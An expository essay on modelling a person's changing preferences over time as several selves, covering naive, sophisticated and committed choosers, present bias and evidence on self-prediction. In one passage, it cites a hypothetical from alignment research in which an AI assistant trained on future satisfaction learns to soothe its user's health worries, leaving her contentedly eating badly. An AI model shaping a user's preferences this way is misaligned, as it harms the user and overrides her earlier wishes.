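# A Person's Successive Selves as Multiple Principals

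## A person as a sequence of selves

People want different things at different times of their lives, and many of their choices take effect later. Standard decision theory, which works out which choices are rational given a person's beliefs and values, assumes one set of values per person, so it offers no guidance when a person's values at different times conflict. One approach, which economists and philosophers have explored since the 1950s, is to treat the person at each time as a separate party with its own preferences, then ask how those parties deal with one another and how anyone acting for all of them should choose.

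Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Refusing would override her current request, while complying would drop an instruction meant for situations like this one. Both requests come from Alice, and nobody else's interests are at stake. She would have much the same problem without an assistant, because she would still have to decide how much her earlier resolution counts.

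A *self*, or time-slice, is a person at one time, with the preferences they hold then. A *principal* is a party on whose behalf somebody makes a choice and whose preferences count in it, such as a lawyer's client. If selves are principals, Alice's assistant has several clients, each of them Alice at a different time, and Alice acts for the same clients when she does the ordering herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) takes a *preference* to be a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. A *utility function* represents such a ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to what the person prefers. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) points out that a function giving four outcomes the values 8, 10, 1 and 2 represents exactly the same attitudes as one giving them 17, 21, 3 and 5. The second list is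 the first doubled with one added, and the two are equivalent in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature. It therefore makes sense to say that one gap between outcomes is twice another, but not that one outcome is worth four times another. The numbers of two different selves also have no common scale, which is a serious obstacle to adding them up.

Write $u_t$ for the utility function of self $t$, and let $x$ and $y$ stand for whole courses of life. Then $u_t(x)$ is how highly the person at time $t$ rates life $x$, including the parts already behind them and the parts still to come. If $x$ is the life in which the assistant goes on refusing and $y$ the life in which it gives in, Alice's trouble is that

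$$u_1(x) > u_1(y) \quad\text{but}\quad u_2(y) > u_2(x).$$

The functions range over whole lives because people have preferences about times other than the present, including times when they will no longer have those preferences. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) writes that he wants to be healthy and honest in the future, and that he wants this even for a future in which he has become lazy and dishonest.

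The economist Robert Strotz had already set things up in this way. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) the person at date $\tau$ ranks entire paths of consumption $C$ by

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction that consumption yields at date $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far $t$ lies from the present. $\Phi_\tau$ plays the part of $u_t$ for the self at $\tau$. Notice that the inner function $u$ is the same for every self. Alice could like salad and burgers exactly as much in June as in March and still fall out with herself, because as the present date moves forward the weights slide along with it. If the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every unit of distance, the slide merely multiplies $\Phi$ by a constant, which is a change of scale, and the selves agree. Under any other weighting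 they can disagree; present bias, an extra discount on everything after the present moment, is the best-known case.

Pettigrew takes utilities to represent something real in a person's mind, which the person consults when deliberating. On this view, Alice has *local* utilities, which are what she values at a given time, and she still has to work out the *global* utilities she will decide by, which may give weight to her local utilities at other times. In the notation above, $u_t$ is local. Pettigrew accepts that there is nothing to combine for anyone who thinks utilities merely summarise a person's preferences over their options, because what Alice prefers now, all things considered, would already include whatever regard she has for her later wishes.

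### Changed values and other changes of mind

In these terms, a preference change is a difference between $u_s$ and $u_t$ that no rescaling removes. Many apparent preference changes do not meet this definition.

New information is the easiest case to set aside. Somebody who buys fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities, and then stops believing that it does, may well switch brands without valuing anything differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that makes this exact. A person gives a fixed value to each fully specified way the world might be. Their attitude to a proposition $X$ is the average of those values over the worlds in which $X$ holds, weighted by how probable each world is. When they learn that $A$ is true, they discard the worlds in which it is false, and their new attitude to $X$ equals their old attitude to $A$ and $X$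 together:

$$U_A(X) = U(A \cap X).$$

The attitude to toothpaste changes without any change in the values of the worlds. So if Alice asks for fast food because she has read that diet makes no difference to her condition, her two selves agree about which complete lives are better, and the assistant only needs to check whether what she read is true.

Satiation works in a similar way. The Alignment Forum post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants oranges if and only if they have eaten apples all week. Their ranking of whole weeks may never have changed, since they could have ranked apples followed by an orange highest from the start. Pettigrew gives a related example, in which he enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday what to deliver on Friday, he should obviously say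 chocolate. He values the pleasure of the taste throughout, and only the dessert that provides it changes. By the same reasoning, a man who loves white-knuckle rides should probably decline if his pension scheme offers him a theme-park trip when he reaches ninety.

Cravings are harder to classify. Eating varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones, though people can often resist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests counting these states as "visceral preferences" within the general framework. One could equally describe a craving as interference with preferences that persist underneath it. If Alice is very hungry for an hour at seven in the evening, the first description makes her a temporary self whose wishes count, while the second implies that the assistant should wait for the hour to pass.

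Some economists go much further and deny that basic tastes change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising all fit a model with stable preferences, in which only information, prices and incomes vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists largely dropped the subject of preference change as a result. The entry argues against their view, partly from introspection and partly because self-restraint and the refinement of taste make little sense if a person's motives cannot change. It adds that belief-driven models, which operate under fairly strict constraints, probably could not reproduce every apparent change.

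Pettigrew's objection seems stronger. He imagines Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Police work would frustrate her as she is, but it would probably also change her, until conformity mattered to her a great deal and the job suited her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. To keep Aneri's values constant, a defender of stable tastes has to find something she wants throughout, and the natural candidate is *getting whatever she endorses at the time*. Pettigrew accepts that one can build a decision rule on this by scoring each moment according to what the person then endorses and adding up the scores. But under this rule, Aneri should join the police however much her values would have to change, so long as they end up a little better served. The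 rule does not protect her present values at all. The stable-taste view therefore gives a rather contentious answer to the question of how to weigh Aneri's earlier and later values, rather than removing the question.

Carroll and colleagues avoid the dispute by modeling changes in a person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. This is mathematically convenient, but it means the model represents a misinformed Alice and an Alice with new values in the same way. Any reason for trusting one more than the other has to come from outside the model.

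### Selves in a line, and voices in a room

Successive selves also differ from the competing parts of a person in some other models. Several economists picture a person as a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer who coexist at each moment, and restraining the doer takes the planner some effort. Popular psychology similarly pairs slow and fast thinking. In both pictures, the two parts struggle over a single act. The Alice of March cannot struggle with the Alice of June because they never exist at the same time, but she can leave instructions or empty the freezer beforehand.

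Strotz compares a person's successive selves to brothers who own a family estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the proceeds, then dies, and the next in line takes over. Each brother cares about a weighted sum of the whole family's utilities, with weights of his own. The brother in charge may put the money in an irrevocable trust, or he may spend it lavishly on his favourites because he knows they will be out of favour later. The notation $u_t$ follows this comparison and represents each self as having a single set of preferences, with any conflict between planner and doer at time $t$ already resolved.

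### Three questions

If Alice's values really have changed, three questions arise. The first is what her selves will do if each acts for itself, including whether the earlier Alice will foresee the later request and what she will do to block it. The second is how someone who acts for all of them, such as the assistant, should combine their preferences. The third is who counts as one of the selves when the choice affects who comes to exist. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the third question by continuing the story. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfies her more reliably than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. This outcome would have horrified the earlier Alice, while the contented Alice, who exists only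 because of what the assistant did, approves of all of it.

Economists study what the selves do on their own, beginning with Strotz. He asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan later will stick to it when nothing unexpected happens, and found that in general they will not. Such a person can bind their future conduct or choose the best of the plans they will actually follow. Economists still work on this problem under the heading of changing utility functions. Shefrin (2025) explains that they typically use the term to mean that people appear to change their minds, putting off until tomorrow what they could do today and then putting it off again the next day.

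Combining the selves' preferences resembles a problem already studied in social choice theory, which is how to turn many people's rankings into a single ranking for the group. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and that the old difficulties of comparing different people's utilities therefore arise within a single life. He concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that customers' own preferences should settle what they get, has no meaning for choices over time, because it does not specify which date's customer is sovereign. In practice, he thought that Mr Smith in the mid-1950s was probably as good a judge as anybody between his 1960 and 1970 selves, provided that none of his own immediate pleasure was at stake. Pettigrew's book tries at length to improve on this by using weighted averages of the selves' utilities.

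Philosophers of prudence took up the remaining question of who counts. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, observed that a person's concepts of the good at different times may conflict radically, which makes it hard to say what a prudent life would be. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supplied many of the cases that later writers use. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, then singled out the case in which the choice itself determines the later preferences. For example, you may know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single you will prefer being married. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, describes such a choice as creating one of two possible future selves. Consulting the later selves will not help, because the decision determines which of them will exist.

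All of this relies on comparing one person's selves to separate people, and philosophers disagree about how far the comparison holds. John Rawls held that now and later are equally parts of one life, so position in time alone is no rational reason to care more or less about any part of it. For Parfit, a person is a succession of overlapping selves, connected to varying degrees by memory, bodily continuity and likeness of character, and the divisions between the stages of a life may be as deep as those between individuals. In a blog post, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew traces the idea back to David Hume and, on a reading that scholars dispute, to the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self. The dispute matters more for some questions than for others. Strotz could predict that people will abandon their plans without any theory of what a person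 is. But Pettigrew writes in the post of something like a moral duty to one's future selves, and of debts of gratitude to past selves who made sacrifices, and those claims require the comparison to hold in much more than a formal sense.

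## How naive, sophisticated and committed choosers plan

A person who is going to change their mind may fail to foresee it, may plan around it, or may take steps to prevent it. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a potential addict for whom these three responses lead to different outcomes. This person is curious about a drug and can abstain or try it. If they try it, they will later have to decide whether to stop.

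```
now                  later
 |-- abstain ----------------------> never uses the drug
 |-- try it ----|-- stop ----------> brief experiment
                |-- carry on ------> addiction
```

At the start, the choosers prefer a brief experiment to abstinence, and abstinence to addiction. Once they have tried the drug, they would rather continue than stop.

A naive chooser picks whichever of the three outcomes they currently like best and takes the first step towards it. At the next decision they choose again, using the preferences they have by then. So they try the drug intending to stop, and become addicted. A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from the last decision. They predict that their later self would carry on after trying the drug, so they rule out trying it and stopping. That leaves abstinence and addiction, and they abstain. A committed chooser tries the drug and then stops,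 because they make sure beforehand that they will have to, perhaps by buying a single dose in a place they are about to leave for good.

The same procedures apply to spending. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) defines them for a person who divides a sum of money over three periods and whose preferences change from $u_1$ to $u_2$ after the first. The naive chooser uses $u_1$ to decide how much to spend in period one, then uses $u_2$ to divide what is left. The sophisticated chooser first works out how $u_2$ would divide every sum that might be left, then uses $u_1$ to choose how much to spend in period one. Selden and Wei also mention the resolute chooser, who makes a plan at the start and sticks to it after their tastes change. The resolute chooser spends the same amounts as the committed chooser without any device to enforce the plan, but this does not explain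 why the later self follows it.

With many periods, the sophisticated chooser needs a rule $\sigma$ that specifies what each self will do in every situation it might inherit. The rule is an intrapersonal equilibrium if, for every self $t$ and every situation $s$,

$$\sigma(t,s)\in\arg\max_a\; u_t(a,\sigma\mid s),$$

where $u_t(a,\sigma\mid s)$ is the value, to self $t$, of doing $a$ now and leaving the rest to $\sigma$. Notice that the rule covers situations that never come about. The potential addict who abstains does so because of what they would do after trying the drug.

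Strotz called the naive chooser a spendthrift, the committed chooser's strategy precommitment, and the sophisticated chooser's strategy consistent planning. The terms "naive" and "sophisticated" apparently come from Robert Pollak, according to *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2006). Strotz committed himself by taking his university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people would bind themselves far more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they are not, they will often pay to keep their options open.

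### When the three choosers agree

The choice of procedure makes no difference if the later selves have no reason to depart from the plan. Strotz's selves are sure to agree only under exponential discounting, where the weight λ shrinks by the same proportion with every unit of distance in time, so that $\lambda(t)=k^t$. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide money between 1957 and 1958 uses the ratio $\lambda(2)/\lambda(1)$. In 1957 the same person uses $\lambda(1)/\lambda(0)$ and will confirm the plan only if the two ratios are equal.

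Tyson notes, however, that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind if the weights depend only on distance in time. They could also depend on the calendar date. If the self at date $t$ gives date $s$ the weight $g(s)/g(t)$, all the selves agree, whatever the shape of $g$. Someone who always cares twice as much about their birthday as about any other day will save champagne for it and not open the bottle early.

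Present bias breaks the pattern. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin ask the reader to choose in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Virtually everyone, they suggest, would take the seven hours. But on the morning of 1 April, most people would be inclined to put the work off. The β-δ model, which Edmund Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson took up in the 1990s, accounts for this with one extra number. If $v_\tau$ is the satisfaction a person gets in period $\tau$, self $t$ maximises

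$$u_t = v_t+\beta\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T}\delta^{\tau-t}v_\tau .$$

The factor δ represents ordinary exponential discounting. β applies equally to everything after the present, so it cancels out when the self compares two future dates. In February, β multiplies both amounts of work, and the person prefers seven hours to eight. On 1 April, β multiplies only the later work, and with δ equal to 1 the person procrastinates if $8\beta<7$, that is, if β is below 7/8.

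### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin apply the model to a task that a person must do exactly once. On one of the next four Saturdays, you have to write a report and miss that day's film. The films get better each week: a mediocre one, a good one, a great one, and finally one with Johnny Depp. Missing them lowers your utility by 3, 5, 8 and 13, respectively. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever you write it. Let β be 1/2 and δ be 1. Each Saturday you can decide whether to write the report that day, but you cannot commit to a later date.

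An unbiased person, with β equal to 1, writes the report on the first Saturday, when it costs least.

The naive chooser compares a cost of 3 today with half of 5 next week. Since 2.5 is less than 3, they go to the cinema and intend to write the report the following Saturday. That Saturday they compare 5 with half of 8 and go again. On the third Saturday they compare 8 with half of 13 and go again. They write the report on the fourth Saturday and miss the film they most wanted to see.

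The sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the third Saturday. They would put the report off that day, since half of 13 is 6.5, which is less than 8. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore mean writing the report on the fourth, so they would write it that day, since 5 is less than 6.5. Because they know this on the first Saturday, they can safely go to the mediocre film and procrastinate for only one week.

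O'Donoghue and Rabin then keep the numbers but turn the costs into rewards. You have a coupon for one film and cannot afford to pay for another. The unbiased person waits for the Depp film, which is worth 13. The naive chooser also plans to wait, but values future rewards at half, so the Depp film counts as 6.5. That is more than the films on the first two Saturdays, worth 3 and 5, so they wait. It is less than the great film on the third Saturday, worth 8, so they use the coupon then.

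Foresight now makes things worse. The sophisticated chooser knows that they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would compare the good film, worth 5, with half of 8, and take the good film. On the first Saturday they therefore compare 3 with half of 5, and use the coupon on the mediocre film. O'Donoghue and Rabin liken this unwinding to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, where certain defection in the last round undermines cooperation in all the earlier ones.

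| Chooser | Saturday for the report | Saturday for the film |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1st | 4th |
| Naive | 4th | 3rd |
| Sophisticated | 2nd | 1st |
| Committed, binding themselves on the 1st | 2nd | 4th |

The last row follows from the first self's valuations, which are 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5 in both stories. That self would choose the smallest cost and the largest reward. A way of binding later selves would therefore not help the sophisticated report-writer, who already gets the date they want, but it would help the sophisticated film-goer a good deal. The naive chooser would see no need for it in either story, since they expect to stick to their plan anyway.

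In both stories the sophisticated chooser acts before the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that sophisticated choosers never act later than naive ones. The naive chooser compares acting now with acting on the best remaining date. The sophisticated chooser compares it with acting on the date when they really would, which cannot be better than the best, so waiting never looks more attractive to them than to the naive chooser. This effect can outweigh present bias, so that a sophisticated chooser acts earlier than an unbiased one and might seem unusually patient to someone who saw only their behaviour. Suppose a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, and the televised sport they would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. An unbiased student writes it on Saturday. The sophisticated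 student, with β still at 1/2, foresees that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, and writes it on Friday night to prevent that.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a very slight present bias can significantly harm a naive chooser when an activity's burdens are immediate, and a sophisticated chooser when the rewards are immediate.

Backward reasoning sometimes gives peculiar plans. Suppose β is 1/2 and the cost of a task grows by half each week. A sophisticated chooser would do the task in the final week because they must, put it off in the week before, do it in the week before that, and keep alternating back to the first week. So they start at once if the number of weeks is odd and wait a week if it is even. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, finds this a bit strange and potentially unrealistic. He attributes it partly to the equilibrium concept and partly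 to the starkness of the problem, since a later model with uncertainty and no final date gives steadier behaviour. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, objects more broadly that the approach assumes people carry out slow, deliberate reasoning quickly and without effort.

### Partial naivety

Many people know that they procrastinate but underestimate how much. Economists model this with a second number, $\hat\beta$, the present bias that a person expects their later selves to have. It ranges from the true β, for a fully sophisticated chooser, to 1, for a fully naive one. The person first forecasts what their later selves will do, working backward from the end as if each of them had the bias $\hat\beta$. They then use that forecast and their true β to decide what to do today.

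Sarver applies this to the report-writing example, with β still at 1/2. If $\hat\beta$ is 5/8 or more, the person behaves like the fully naive chooser and finishes on the fourth Saturday. If it is below 8/13, they behave like the sophisticated chooser and finish on the second. In the narrow range between 8/13 and 5/8, they write the report on the first Saturday, as an unbiased person would, but they do so because of a mistaken forecast. They expect to skip the second Saturday and work on the third at a cost of 8, which they discount to 4, more than today's cost of 3. In fact they would skip the third Saturday too. A more accurate forecast would have led them to wait a week, so the finishing date does not move steadily from the fourth Saturday to the second as foresight improves.

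Sarver shows that, for any given task, someone whose $\hat\beta$ is close enough to their β behaves exactly as a sophisticated chooser would. But however small the error, there is some other task on which it will make them behave differently. Suppose β is 0.5, $\hat\beta$ is 0.6, and the cost of doing the task grows by 80 per cent each week. Waiting a week always looks worthwhile, because the person weighs next week's cost at 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times the cost of acting now. They also always expect to act next week, because they believe their next self will weigh the cost of waiting another week at 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 times the cost of acting immediately. So they put the task off every week until the deadline, while its cost keeps growing.

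### Spreading money over time

Someone who saves must decide how much to leave for later selves, who will spend it in their own way, whereas someone with a single task decides only when to act. Suppose a person has 120 to spend over three periods and earns no interest. They have the same β of 1/2 and δ of 1, and their utility from spending $c$ in a period is $\ln c$, so the best plan divides the money in proportion to each period's weight. The first self's weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so it plans to spend 60, 30 and 30, and a committed chooser follows that plan. The naive chooser spends 60 and then replans. The second self weights the two remaining periods at 1 and 1/2, so it divides the remaining 60 into 40 and 20.

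A sophisticated chooser knows from the outset that the second self will spend two thirds of whatever it inherits. If the first self leaves $S$, its utility is

$$\ln(120-S)+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2S}{3}+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{S}{3}=\ln(120-S)+\ln S+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac29 .$$

With logarithmic utility, the second self's behaviour only adds a constant to the first self's utility. The first self would still prefer an even split, but this doesn't affect how much it should leave. The best $S$ is 60, so the sophisticated chooser also spends 60, 40 and 20.

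Pollak discovered this in 1968. Selden and Wei explain that somebody watching these purchases could not tell that the person's tastes had changed, because a person with fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would spend the money the same way. They call such a plan effectively consistent and show that some non-logarithmic preferences also produce it.

In general, though, the two choosers save different amounts. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) study utility functions of the form $c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, where a larger θ means extra spending loses its value faster and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. They prove that when the selves disagree, the sophisticated chooser saves a larger share of their wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1, except towards the very end, when both save the same share. In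 the three-period example with θ = 2, the sophisticated chooser saves about 70.7 in the first period and the naive chooser 70.3. With θ = 1/2, the sophisticated chooser saves 37.2 and the naive chooser 40. These gaps are small, but Groneck and colleagues calculate that they can be large over a longer life for plausible values of θ.

Two opposing considerations explain the pattern. The first self thinks the second will divide the savings badly, so each unit saved will do less good than it could. This is a reason to save less, but also a reason to save more, to make up for the waste. When θ is 1, the two reasons cancel out. Groneck and colleagues find it surprising that the direction of the effect depends only on θ, since the selves disagree only because of the discounting. The result also means that making present-biased people aware of their bias would not always get them to save more, contrary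 to the natural guess.

The result depends on each self spending a fixed proportion of its wealth, and it fails if people face uncertain wages or limits on borrowing. In those cases, the amount one self leaves can change the proportion the next self spends, so a sophisticated chooser can influence later selves in a way that a naive chooser never considers. Groneck and colleagues report that in 2023 Peter Maxted found the same dividing line, θ = 1, for people who live indefinitely and decide continuously.

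### Pollak's correction

Pollak's paper also corrected a mistake in Strotz's account of the sophisticated chooser. Strotz had concluded that someone who cannot bind their later selves should discount exponentially, at the rate their true weights are falling at the present instant. He reached this conclusion by assuming that each self can rearrange its spending within a very short interval but takes the interval's total and all later spending as fixed. This leaves out the most important decision, which is how much to pass on to later selves who will respond to what they get.

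The error can be large. Imagine a person with logarithmic utility, no interest and no final date, who gives satisfaction $t$ years away a weight of $1/(1+0.05t)^2$. These weights start at 1 and fall at an initial rate of 10 per cent a year, so by Strotz's rule the person should spend their remaining wealth at 10 per cent a year. The correct rate is the present weight divided by the sum of all the weights, as in the three-period example. The weights add up to 20, so the rate is 5 per cent a year for both naive and sophisticated choosers.

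Strotz worked in continuous time, where an equilibrium is hard to define. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) explains that a self who changes its behaviour for a single instant has no effect on anything, so no self could gain by departing from a plan and every plan would count as an equilibrium. Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak proposed the first formal remedy in 2006. In their definition, each self controls a short interval of length ε, and a plan is an equilibrium if the gain from doing something else during the interval, divided by ε, does not stay above zero as ε shrinks.

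Tyson thinks this work on sophisticated choosers had an unfortunate side effect. When economists began to apply the theory in the 1990s, they cited Pollak and his successors as precedents for treating people as sophisticated. But Pollak and his successors had only been trying to repair Strotz's analysis, and had not asked whether real people reason this way. Tyson also works out the path of a naive planner, who at each moment follows the start of a plan they are about to discard. The path therefore consists entirely of first steps, and Tyson quotes earlier economists who objected that such a path makes no sense afterwards from any point of view.

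### When backward reasoning gives no answer

Pollak's method requires each self to have a best choice, given what the later selves will do. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed that a self may not have one. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give a simple numerical version with four periods, where β is 1/2, δ is 1, and satisfaction equals the amount consumed.

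The first self picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ. The second self can consume 0.4, which leaves the person with 1 in each of the last two periods. Or it can consume 1, which leaves the third self to choose between γ immediately and 1 in the last period, with nothing in the other period.

The third self values the later payment at 1/2, so it takes γ if γ is more than 1/2 and waits if γ is less. When the two are equal it is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then does what the self before it would want, which is to wait. The second self gets 1.4 by consuming 0.4. If it consumes 1, it gets 1.5 when the third self is going to wait, but no more than 1.4 when the third self is going to take γ. It therefore makes the sacrifice only when γ is above 1/2. (At 0.8 it is indifferent, and the same convention applies.)

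The first self wants the second to make the sacrifice and wants γ to be as small as possible. Setting γ to 0.51 gives the first self 1.69, and 0.501 gives it 1.699. But at exactly 0.5, the third self waits, the second self consumes 1, and the first self gets only 1.5. Any γ above 0.5 can be improved by moving it slightly closer to 0.5, so no choice is best.

The problem would disappear if amounts had to be in whole pennies, since the first self would choose 0.51. Gul and Pesendorfer likewise have no difficulty when there are finitely many levels of consumption. But economists normally treat money as continuous so that they can use calculus, and Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the example is not an isolated case. If preferences are continuous and increasing, and successive selves disagree even over very small stakes, backward reasoning cannot solve some problems once there are more than three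 periods.

The difficulty arises because the third self is indifferent when γ is exactly 1/2. If it took γ in that case, the second self would make the sacrifice, the first self would get 1.7, and 0.5 would be the first self's best choice. The third self would have to break the tie against the second self's wishes. No fixed rule for breaking ties works in every case, because another problem might lead to the same point after the same consumption but need the tie broken the other way. Peleg and Yaari therefore treated the selves as players in a game and let each one's behaviour depend on the options that earlier selves had faced, as well as on what they had consumed. In 1980 Steven Goldman proved that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions when the number of periods is finite.

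Gul and Pesendorfer accept that this solves the problem of existence, but they point out that a person's behaviour may then jump abruptly when their options change only slightly, and most of the reason for using a continuous model is lost. They propose a different kind of preference, in which people can resist temptation at a cost. In the simplest case, a person rates a menu $z$ of options by

$$W(z)=\max_{x\in z}\,[\,u(x)+\alpha w(x)\,]-\alpha\max_{y\in z}w(y),$$

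where $u$ is what they want before temptation arises, $w$ is how tempting an option is, and α is how hard temptation is to resist. The cost of choosing $x$ is α times the gap between its temptation and that of the most tempting thing on the menu. If α is very large, resisting is never worth it and the person always gives in, as a later self does in Strotz's model. With a finite α, an option that is barely more tempting than another costs very little to refuse, so the sudden switch at one half goes away and a best choice always exists. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that for any finite set of options, some value of α reproduces the predictions of Strotz's model exactly, which means that no finite collection of observed choices could tell the two apart. One consequence is that options which nobody takes can still make a person worse off, because they have to be resisted.

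Unlike everyone else in this section, they also use the menus people choose beforehand to infer what those people expect their later selves to do, instead of assuming it. If Alice would rather have an empty freezer than a full one, and thinks a full one no better than one with only the fast food in it, then she evidently expects to eat the fast food. Her later behaviour shows whether she was right. A sophisticated chooser should rate a menu the same after it loses an option they are not going to take, whereas a naive chooser will mind losing an option they wrongly expected to take.

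This leads Gul and Pesendorfer to question whether there are several selves with different preferences. On Strotz's reading, Alice benefits her morning self at the expense of her evening self when she empties the freezer in the morning. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading, she may have the same preferences all day. She most prefers to eat well with no fast food in the house, then to give in when there is some, and least of all to resist it. Emptying the freezer then benefits her in the evening as well as in the morning. Her choices are the same on either reading.

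## How well people foresee their own later preferences

To tell whether a real person is naive or sophisticated, researchers need to know how the person now wants to behave later, how they expect to behave, and how they then behave. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) explain how to compare the three in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. If wishes and behaviour differ, expectations that match the behaviour suggest sophistication, and expectations that match the wishes suggest naivety.

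### Predictions and behaviour

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people for seven weeks. At various wages, participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. They also predicted what they would choose when a later date arrived, and their predictions reflected only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. $\hat\beta$, the β they expected their later selves to have, was therefore about 0.97 or 0.98, which is close to complete naivety.

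The same participants wanted 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had just finished a batch than when they were about to start one. Augenblick and Rabin attribute this to projection bias, people's tendency to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones. So a person's forecast of what they will want later can depend on how tired they are when they make it.

People seem to be much better at predicting other people's present bias than their own. *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2025) estimated an actual β of 0.82 in an online experiment with a similar design. Participants predicted a β of 0.87 for other people, which captures most of the bias, but 1.03 for themselves, which implies no present bias. Those with the largest gap between the two predictions also tended to be overoptimistic, compared with others, about how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would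 have for it.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from gyms. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), examined three years of records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17, compared with $10 on a ten-visit pass. They lost about $600 each over their membership.

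Health club members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their membership, at a cost of $187, when they could have cancelled by letter. A sophisticated chooser might pay a flat fee to encourage their later selves to go, since each further visit is then free, but this doesn't explain the delay in cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that people with consistent preferences and accurate expectations would have delayed by no more than about ten days. They think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could account for most of what they found. Their direct evidence about expectations is weaker. Health club users predicted 9.5 visits for the coming month, against an actual average of 4.17, but the predictions came from 48 people in a Californian shopping mall and the attendance records from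 clubs in New England.

Newer experiments by Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty had similar results. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) reports that most participants could not anticipate their own future actions and use this to make better decisions now.

Experience helps people predict their later preferences. *Learning about one's self* describes an experiment in which participants worked on two set dates and, in the week before each, predicted their effort. They were naive at first, but they learned from the first date about as well as a rational observer would have, even when the second task was different. The experiment doesn't show how people would learn about a change that happens only once in a life.

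### Demand for commitment

Economists have often treated a wish to bind oneself as a sign of sophistication, because a naive chooser sees no need for it. By that measure, sophistication is fairly rare. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) cites two field studies in which only 28 and 35 per cent of people accepted a free commitment device.

Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked participants how often they would go over the next four weeks if they received various sums per visit, and how much they would pay for such an incentive. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. Someone who would pay more than that must also value the incentive for getting them to the gym. On average, participants were willing to pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit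 by their later selves, so they had some awareness that they would otherwise go less often than they wanted. Carrera and colleagues then observed actual attendance and estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average $\hat\beta$ of 0.84.

They also offered participants a choice between $80 outright and $80 on condition that they went to the gym a certain number of times. The second option could never pay more than the first, so its only attraction was as a commitment. Even so, 64 per cent chose it when the condition was eight visits, 49 per cent when it was twelve and 32 per cent when it was sixteen. This is not clear evidence of widespread sophistication, because between 27 and 34 per cent also accepted contracts that paid only if they went *less* often than a given number of times. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, and Carrera and colleagues conclude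 that many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth.

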